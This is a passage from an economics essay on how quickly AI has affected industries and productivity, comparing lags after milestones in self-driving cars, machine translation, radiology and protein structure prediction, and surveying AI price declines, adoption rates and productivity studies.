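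Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objects that a fixed lag is too optimistic. Many poorer countries never fully developed as richer ones did, and much of the world still lacks full use of electricity. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Andersen adds that AI could automate the low-wage manufacturing that the few successful countries used to catch up. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming a fixed lag is probably too generous.

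The model also leaves out trade and capital flows. Demand for minerals and energy could bring some of the boom to poorer countries early, but investors might move their money to the frontier, where returns would be higher. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) models these flows and finds that faster progress in AI strengthens the economic position of the United States through 2100, because capital flows to the countries with the most advanced technology. The outflow would slow growth elsewhere but help the frontier build machines faster, so its net effect on the doubling time is unclear.

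## AI milestones before ChatGPT and what followed them

AI researchers reached several well-known milestones years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four are old enough to show what tends to happen next: those in self-driving cars, machine translation, medical scan reading and protein structure prediction. The lag in each case is the time from the milestone to the first measurable effect on prices, output or employment in one industry. Such an effect is a much smaller change than a doubling of world output, so these lags should be shorter.

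### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself 142 miles across the desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered 7.5 miles. DARPA (2014) recounts that five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and that six of 11 teams finished the 2007 Urban Challenge, in which cars had to obey traffic rules. The 2007 race is the better milestone for a driverless taxi service because, according to DARPA, it was the first time driverless vehicles had mixed with both human-driven and driverless traffic in an urban setting.

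Google started its own self-driving project about two years later and eventually turned it into a company, Waymo. In December 2018, Waymo launched a commercial service near Phoenix, Arizona, for a few hundred people who had already been testing the cars, with trained drivers supervising (Waymo, 2018). About a year later, a small group began taking paid rides without a driver. Waymo opened these rides to the public in October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge (Waymo, 2020).

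The service stayed small for several more years and then grew quickly. Oh reports that Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by the spring of 2026. By October it had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

Rare events caused much of the delay. A car can drive well on almost every trip and still be too dangerous to sell, because fatal accidents are rare among human drivers too. There are about 1.1 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Even if a driverless fleet had no fatal accidents at all, the distance needed to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe would be:

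miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.1 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 270 million

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that some comparisons of self-driving cars' safety with that of human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles, which test fleets of the time would need decades or centuries to drive. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 171 million miles. Companies have therefore had to put cars on the road before mileage alone could prove them safe, and to rely also on other kinds of evidence.

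Waymo's cars still make mistakes in unusual situations. They drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, and on 18 May seven of them entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo took about a month to find and fix the fault, then had the new software in every affected car within two weeks, faster than owners could correct a whole fleet of any earlier technology in this history.

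The need for regulatory approval and public trust also delayed driverless taxis. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but withdrew its cars after its handling of an accident in 2023. Tesla needs permits before it can run fully driverless taxis in California, and an analyst quoted in Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) thought the process could last until 2027.

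Physical equipment now limits growth more than it did in the early years. At roughly 20 rides per car per day, Waymo can serve many more passengers only by buying many more cars, and in 2026 it raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion. It doesn't yet have a large cost advantage, and Maryland Smith (2026) reports that robotaxi rides usually cost more than ordinary ride-hailing. Empty miles and remote assistance may be part of the reason. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, and that cars stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides.

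Effects on ride-hailing drivers became visible around 2025. According to The Rideshare Guy, Gridwise, which collects data from these drivers, found that their hourly pay fell by 3.8 to 6.9 percent over a year in four cities with robotaxis and rose by 1 percent in markets without them. Gridwise Analytics (2026) later found that drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent in five robotaxi cities, about twice the national decline.

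Later data are more mixed. In San Francisco the median fare was $16.95 in both mid-2024 and mid-2026, but Uber and Lyft kept much less of it in 2026, and drivers' quarterly earnings rose by 16 percent. Across the five cities the companies' share of the fare fell by 17.6 percent, while elsewhere it rose by 6.9 percent. These figures come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other local causes. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh 2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. So far, competition from robotaxis may have reduced ride-hailing companies' fees more than fares.

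### Machine translation

In September 2016 Google announced a neural translation system that learned to translate whole sentences instead of piecing phrases together. In Google's tests it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the previous system. Google added it to Google Translate, a free service that hundreds of millions of people already used, and began selling it to businesses within months.

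Translators felt the effects sooner than drivers or doctors. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of US translators has fallen markedly over about five years, and that their share of all employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak. Their typical pay has dropped below the economy-wide level. The decline therefore began around 2020 or 2021, four or five years after the milestone.

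Counting from the launch of the neural system makes the lag look too short, however. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app, and found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more. A statistical technique meant to separate cause from coincidence gave the same result. Free translation was therefore already reducing demand for translators before the neural system existed. Counting from the app's release, the lag before translator employment fell was about ten years. The pandemic and, after 2022, chatbots probably contributed to that fall too.

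Machine translation had this effect without being as good as a professional translator. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, described its accuracy and quality as persistently low. But someone reading a hotel review or a foreign news story can put up with mistakes, and companies could pay a translator less to correct a machine's draft than to translate from scratch. Using machine translation also required no permit or new equipment.

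People have kept more of the work where mistakes have serious consequences. Chemjobber (2023), a chemistry blog, quotes the journalist Timothy Lee on legal translators, whose clients may submit documents to courts or agencies that require an expert's signature. A good legal translator also has to understand both countries' legal systems. The blogger had a similar problem with a Chinese patent. Google's translation was mostly adequate, but the blogger found the key detail only by looking up individual characters. Legal and casual translation use the same technology, which suggests that liability and the consequences of errors, not the date of the milestone, explain much of the difference in how fast the work changed.

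### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though the fuller quotation in Inside Story adds that it might take ten. Early results seemed to support his prediction. In November 2017 a Stanford team announced CheXNet, a program that identified pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. Earlier that year, American regulators had cleared a commercial deep-learning tool for analysing heart scans.

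Radiologists were in high demand when the ten years ended in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Experts who spoke to CNN attributed the growth largely to an ageing population and greater use of scans.

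Hinton later admitted that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, though he still thought the direction was right (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). Radiologists also discuss results with other doctors, choose which scans to order and carry out some procedures. Most of the early programs looked for one condition, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. A hospital that let a program read scans alone would be liable for a missed cancer, and some malpractice insurers exclude errors made by AI. American hospitals also usually receive no extra payment for using AI on a scan, so a tool has to save staff time to be worth buying.

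An AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Employment figures would not show this gain if hospitals used the time to examine more patients. The radiology case is therefore good evidence that AI did not replace radiologists within ten years, but weaker evidence that it did not raise their output.

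The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training radiologists. The advice was riskier because training takes so long. A writer in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and still had several years of specialist training left in 2024. The advice was sound only if AI would replace radiologists, not just outperform them at reading images, by about the time such students qualified. The writer knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

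### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and knowing the shape helps chemists design drugs that attach to the protein. Finding a protein's shape by experiment could take months or years. In November 2020 AlphaFold, a system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won an international contest by predicting many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind published the program in 2021 and a year later had released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

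Biologists began using AlphaFold almost immediately, but no drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction is on sale yet. DeepMind's parent company founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with the technology, and Isomorphic announced its first contracts with large drug makers, Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to begin human trials in 2025, but by early 2026 he expected them to begin by the end of that year. Medicines that other companies designed with different AI methods reached trials sooner.

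AlphaFold speeds up one early step in drug development. Researchers must still decide which protein to target, find a molecule that is safe and stays in the body long enough, and test it on animals and then on people. The process often takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, including four before animal testing. If AI cut those four years to one, development would still take nine. Better predictions could help more if they raised the success rate in trials, but it will take years of trials to find out whether they do.

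### Comparing the four lags

| Case | Milestone | First paid product | First measurable effect on the industry | Lag from milestone to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 2007 | 2018, with safety drivers | about 2025, on drivers' trips and pay | about 18 years |
| Machine translation | 2016 | 2016 | about 2020–21, on employment | 4–5 years |
| Radiology | 2017 | 2017 | none on employment so far | over 9 years |
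| Protein structures | 2020 | 2024 | none so far | over 6 years |

The date of a technology's first sale was a poor guide to when it would have an effect. Neural translation and AI tools for reading scans went on sale to businesses within about a year of each other, but only translators lost work. Translation had an effect quickly because customers could use the output unedited and often didn't mind mistakes. In the other three cases, a working system was one part of a larger job or product, as an electric motor was one part of a redesigned factory.

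The quickest effect was also very small relative to the economy, since fewer than one American worker in a thousand is a translator. When people switch from a paid translator to a free app, measured spending on translation falls even though they read more foreign text than before.

Four cases are too few to establish a typical lag, and these four are famous partly because their effects were slow or disappointing. Spam filtering, fraud detection and online ad ranking all used machine learning profitably, but none was the subject of a well-known prediction. Including them would probably shorten the average lag. None of the four lags measures the time until an effect on GDP.

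All four systems were also narrow. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because a program that could find pneumonia could do little else. A more general AI might take over many of the remaining tasks without a separate decade of engineering for each. That would remove one large source of delay, but 16,000 more robotaxis would still have to be built, and generality alone would not shorten the time it takes to find out whether a drug helps patients live longer.

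## How fast AI has spread since 2022

Unlike those narrow systems, ChatGPT could draft letters, translate, answer questions and write code, and anyone with a web browser could try it for free. The price of AI has since fallen faster than the price of electricity or computing ever did. More people took up generative AI in two years than had taken up the personal computer in three, though most users still use it for only a small part of their work.

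### The price of a given score

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The price of a token is a poor guide to what AI costs, because newer models are more capable and some write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Researchers therefore hold the quality of the result fixed:

1. Pick a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it, such as 75 percent.
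2. For every model that reaches the score, multiply the number of tokens it uses by the price of a token.
3. At each date, take the cheapest of these models.
4. Measure how fast that lowest cost falls.

Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize work at the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They report that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, the cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

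Roodman and Bye estimate that this decline is four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing, six times as fast as for computing power, 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as for electricity in the century to 1973. The table converts these multiples into yearly falls, assuming that they compare logarithmic rates.

| Technology | Approximate fall in price per year |
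|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed benchmark score | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 47% |
| Computing power | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 13% |
| Electricity, up to 1973 | 5% |

The price of a steam horsepower in British textile mills fell about 60 percent between 1830 and 1870. At a 13-fold decline per year, the price of AI falls by the same percentage in under five months.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it drops 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold over a year, and 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it. If the same pattern holds outside benchmarks, high prices will not delay the use of a new capability for long. At the initial pace, a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it would cost about $13 a year later.

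Researchers at MIT found a somewhat slower decline. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes at a constant score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost fell 5 to 10-fold a year. Across all models, the decline was nearly a factor of two smaller. The 5 to 10-fold range overlaps with Roodman and Bye's range for games (7 to 10-fold) and is below their range for mathematics (16 to 19-fold).

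A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying for part of the price fall. The MIT results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly address this objection. Many firms compete to host these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

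*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gets a much lower figure with a different method. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability rating per model, then estimates how the list price per token changed for a given rating across all models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent, but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A method that followed each model's own price, as statistical agencies often do, recorded a fall of only 7 percent a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that sold at about the same price as the old ones.

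The 13-fold fall in price applies to a buyer who wants a fixed standard of work and always switches to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's index describes a different buyer and is closer to what a statistician would need to adjust national output for the quality of AI services. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one, but the test was weak because its token counts came from a single date in 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest.

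How far the cost of using AI has fallen can depend heavily on the measure. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, reports that the cost of reaching a given overall score has fallen sharply. But the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents with models from before 2026 to 3.9 cents with models from July 2026 onwards. Cheaper models can now answer the questions, but answers have also grown longer.

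The newest capabilities are also getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. About half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond over time coincided with higher spending.

### Trying AI and working with it

Estimates of how many Americans use AI range from about three-quarters to a few percent, depending on what counts as use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) presents a survey from a trade association of technology companies. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey of 5,119 people and PNC Bank's records of its customers' card payments. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman) reports polling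 by Ipsos. The fullest series is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which combines nine surveys of working-age adults and also reports how much of their working time they say involves AI.

| Measure, United States, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | Wham |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | Harvard University |
| Adults who have ever used a chatbot | 49% | Illingworth |
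| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% | Edelman |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | Harvard University |
| Households that pay for a subscription | about 2% | Illingworth |

Estimates of how many people have tried AI vary between surveys, probably because the questions and samples differ, but all the surveys find that regular use is much rarer. Some 40.5 percent of workers use AI at work, and AI is used in 5.3 percent of all work hours, which suggests that the average user spends about 13 percent of their working time using it, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Frequent use is growing quickly. In the Ipsos polls, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent by August.

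The share of hours counts only time when a person is working with AI. It leaves out AI that runs unattended, such as a program that sorts a company's invoices overnight. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent and then lets it work for three hours may report only the ten minutes.

AI use is limited within occupations as well as across the workforce. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Workers used AI for a wide range of tasks, but for most of them, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. Clerical and administrative workers used it less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs, perhaps because of rules on compliance and data privacy. Workers with more freedom over how they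 did their jobs used it more than predicted. If those explanations are right, employers' rules and habits are already keeping workers from using AI for some tasks it could do.

Business surveys long gave much lower figures for AI use than surveys of workers. In February 2024 the Census Bureau found that 5.4 percent of American firms used generative AI, but by that August more than a quarter of workers used it for their jobs. Many employees had started using it on their own initiative. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, so it may overstate use among businesses in general. It also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt a department around AI.

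OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. That is less than 0.05 percent of world output, which is about $110 trillion. Steam engines accounted for 0.4 percent of British national income in 1800–30, when they added almost nothing to growth. About nine companies with OpenAI's revenue would together reach that share of world output. Revenue leaves out the value of free use, but it shows how little of the world's spending goes directly to AI services.

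Use also varies greatly between countries. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided each country's share of the use of Claude, the AI system made by their employer Anthropic, by its share of the world's working-age population. The result was 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The gap may be smaller for all AI systems combined, since these figures cover only Claude. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use, close to its share of world output at market exchange rates.

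### Compared with computers and the internet

In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking American workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the wording to ask about generative AI. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, compared with 25 percent who said they used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer.

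The difference was larger when home use was included. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer after three. By August 2026, AI use at work was about 44 percent on the measure that the Harvard University tracker uses for comparison with computers. AI had reached that level in a third of the time that computers took.

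Bick and colleagues start each count from the first mass-market product. This makes computer adoption look slightly faster, since the 1984 question covered any computer and some of those who said yes were probably using large business machines that predated the IBM PC. It also leaves out earlier commercial AI products. OpenAI made GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, fully available to customers in November 2021, but counting from then adds only a year.

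Free access makes the comparison harder to interpret. Trying ChatGPT costs nothing, whereas in 1984 an employer had to spend thousands of dollars to put a computer on a desk, and few would have done so for a worker who needed it for five minutes a day. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the comparison ignores both this difference in cost and the hours people spend using each technology. They doubt that technologies spread faster today than they used to. The surveys show that AI reached its first users unusually fast, but nobody has comparable figures for the share of working hours spent at computers in 1984, so the surveys cannot show whether AI is changing work faster than computers did.

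### Will the lag be shorter this time?

Electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farmhouses after it reached the cities, and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most homes. Appel and colleagues give several reasons for AI's fast start. AI runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have, and users can instruct it in ordinary language, without special training. The models also keep improving, and a provider can upgrade every customer without anyone replacing equipment.

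These advantages mostly apply to the first use of AI. Factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only after they had changed their buildings and methods, and they would still have had to learn how to design the new plants if the motors had arrived sooner. The argument for a much shorter lag therefore depends on whether AI can also speed up the reorganisation.

Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI might speed up its own adoption. In the past, skilled workers had to work out how to use a new technology in each new setting, as engineers did when they redesigned factories for electric motors. AI could do some of that work itself. For example, an insurance company could have it write the software that connects to old records, draft new procedures for handling claims and answer employees' questions about them.

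People are handing more work to AI, though this is only indirect evidence for Korinek's idea. The share of Claude conversations in which a user delegated a whole task rose from 27 percent to 39 percent over the eight months to August 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use involved automating a task. These figures don't show that AI has redesigned how a firm works.

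Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis who has studied how earlier technologies spread, expects AI to take a long time to spread. In an interview reported in *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that cutting the lag to three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". Counted from ChatGPT's release, a lag of three to five years would end between late 2025 and late 2027, and a lag of 20 to 30 years would end between 2042 and 2052.

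Kalyani's explanation is that nobody knows in advance which uses of a technology will matter. Firms find them by trial and error, and other firms then copy what works. Digital maps, for example, at first seemed to make a New York taxi licence more valuable, but Uber then used the same kind of technology to undermine the licensing system. More capable AI could suggest and test many more ideas, but a business still has to try them on real customers to learn which are profitable.

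Lichtenberg adds that AI has sped up only some of the steps in making a finished product. For example, two people who have to meet must still find a time and attend, even if AI prepared their papers quickly. Kalyani and two colleagues searched about 490,000 transcripts of calls between companies and investors and found that about 95 percent of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains executives expected rather than gains already made. That share had barely changed since 2023.

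In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani likewise argued that human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability does. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, so a new benchmark record is not evidence against their view. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that someone can easily check and on open-ended work.

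That gap matters for Korinek's suggestion. Software that connects two databases is easy to check, because it either passes its tests or fails. Deciding which departments to merge is open-ended, and a company may not learn for years whether it chose well. AI may therefore shorten the technical part of a reorganisation far more than the managerial part.

Appel and colleagues, though impressed by the speed of adoption, used Anthropic's business data to identify another obstacle. For complex work, AI needs a lot of information about the company, much of it scattered across old systems or known only to particular employees. Some firms will have to modernise their data and change how they work before AI can use this information.

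Those who expect a shorter lag can argue that the 20 to 30 years come from technologies that could not help firms adopt them. An AI agent could interview employees, write down what they know and clean up old records, work that once took consultants years. New firms can also start without old procedures, and would put competitive pressure on established ones. But new firms need time to win customers and hire staff, and in fields such as banking and medicine they also need licences. Established firms can give an AI agent access to their records only as fast as their managers and lawyers allow.

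### Which of the old delays remain

**Price** delayed steam and electricity for decades but is unlikely to delay AI for long. Appel and colleagues found that business customers were not very sensitive to price. The tasks these customers used Claude for most tended to cost more than other tasks, which suggests that they cared more about whether AI could do a task well. Further price falls will therefore speed up adoption less than the record figures suggest, except for long agent tasks on the newest and most expensive models.

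**Immature technology** now delays adoption by months or a few years, whereas steam users waited about 70 years for a suitable high-pressure boiler. Reliability is the main exception, because a model that is usually right may save little time if an employee has to check every answer. Rapid progress can also give firms a reason to wait, since a system built around this year's model may be out of date next year.

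**Old equipment** does little to slow the spread of AI in desk work, because AI runs on the computers already there. But the companies that supply AI still have to build data centres. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for about a million American homes, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power in use grows at the same rate, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given task to a third each year, the amount of work AI could do at a fixed quality would rise about 7.5-fold a year. Newer models that use more computing power per task would absorb some of that increase. For physical work, most of the old delay remains, because somebody has to make the robots, vehicles and machines and then replace equipment that still works.

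The two sides disagree most about the delay caused by reorganisation, and AI has not been in use long enough for the evidence to settle the question. AI can already do much of the programming, documentation and training involved, but managers still have to agree on a new structure, employees have to accept it, and the firm has to find out whether it works.

Waiting for regulators, courts and clinical trials, whose pace individual firms cannot change, caused a large part of the delay for driverless taxis and drugs designed with AI. Hospitals and construction companies face nearly all of these waits. A lag of three to five years is most plausible for a software company that can test its own product and release it the same day, because it faces few of them.

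## What AI has done to output and productivity so far

AI has improved especially quickly at programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

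American output per hour has changed far less. It rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

Part of the gap arises because a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so someone still needs to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours and checking the model's attempt takes three. The person spends three hours if the attempt succeeded and 30 if it failed, an average of 16.5, so AI saves 39 percent of the person's time. If checking takes ten hours, the saving falls to 13 percent.

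Most of METR's tasks also have answers that are easy to check. Models did much worse on some tasks METR tried that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most jobs include some work that calls for judgment.

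### Experiments on single tasks

Several studies have compared people working with and without AI. METR ran the experiments on programmers who maintain open-source software. Baily and colleagues list the other five studies.

| First published | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | open-source programmers from METR's earlier experiment | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
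| 2026 | newly recruited open-source programmers | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |
| 2025 | 16 experienced open-source programmers | 19% more time |
| 2024 | 4,867 programmers at three large companies | 26% more tasks completed |
| 2023 | 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks completed, 25% faster |
| 2023 | about 5,000 customer support workers | 14% more problems solved per hour |
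| 2023 | 453 professionals doing writing tasks | 40% less time |
| 2023 | 95 freelance programmers | 56% less time |

In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. People's own estimates of the time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence, though many surveys rely on them.

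METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when the tools were better and programmers had grown used to them. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Both choices removed cases in which AI probably helped most, so METR thought the true time saving was probably larger than it estimated. As AI gets more useful, finding people willing to work without it for an experiment becomes harder.

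The largest gain came from the most artificial task, in which the 95 freelancers all wrote the same small web server from scratch. The 4,867 programmers, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, were doing their normal jobs, and their output rose much less. In the customer support study, the employer introduced an AI assistant gradually, so researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't have it yet. The newest workers became about a third more productive, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The consultants did well on most tasks, but the researchers had included one that they expected AI to get wrong, and on it consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

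All studies published before 2026 tested models far behind today's best, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But researchers tend to study tasks that suit AI, so the results may overstate the gain across a whole job. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, and the records showed no detectable effect on their pay or hours.

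A rough calculation shows how large these gains could be for a whole economy:

gain in output per hour = share of hours spent using AI × gain in each of those hours

Americans spend 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, according to Harvard University's tracker. If workers got 14 percent more done in those hours, as in customer support, total output per hour would be 0.7 percent higher. With the 26 percent gain from the three companies, it would be 1.4 percent higher. Over the four years since ChatGPT's release, these gains would average 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points a year. The estimate leaves out AI agents that run unattended, which could make it much too low. It also assumes that workers use all the time they save to produce more.

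### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February 2026 by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but over 80 percent said it had not affected their employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

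They expected more from the next three years, forecasting that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Even if they are right, AI would add less than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

Executives may not notice a small effect, since a firm whose productivity rises by 1 percent has no obvious way to tell whether AI was responsible. Still, in a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Baily and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI also saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, although many reported lower costs in particular departments.

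Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, offers one explanation in *The AI Moment* (2026). She describes banks that use AI to review documents for loan applications. This saves time and money, but the banks still handle each loan in the same sequence of steps. Daly compares this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

Some studies of firms are more positive. The Atlanta Fed surveyed nearly 750 American executives and published the results in March 2026. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, the executives generally reported productivity gains, with the largest in finance, professional services and other highly skilled sectors. They attributed most of the gains to efficiency and new products rather than extra equipment. The two surveys have different samples, and a firm can report a gain in one activity even if its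 overall productivity hasn't changed.

Tania Babina and colleagues compared firms by how much the share of AI specialists in their workforce grew, which avoided relying on executives' opinions. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between firms) went with TFP growth that was 7.5 percentage points higher over the six years from 2018 to 2024, or a little over one point a year. This is a large difference, but successful firms may also have had more money to hire AI specialists. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so much of the AI was of older kinds, such as systems that predict demand or detect fraud.

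### How building AI enters GDP

Data centres add to GDP while companies are still building them. How much they add depends on where the equipment comes from, because statisticians calculate GDP from spending like this:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and other equipment, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the $6 billion of imports, because the equipment was produced abroad, and American GDP rises by $4 billion. The subtraction removes imports that the investment figure had already included, and does not mean that they made Americans poorer.

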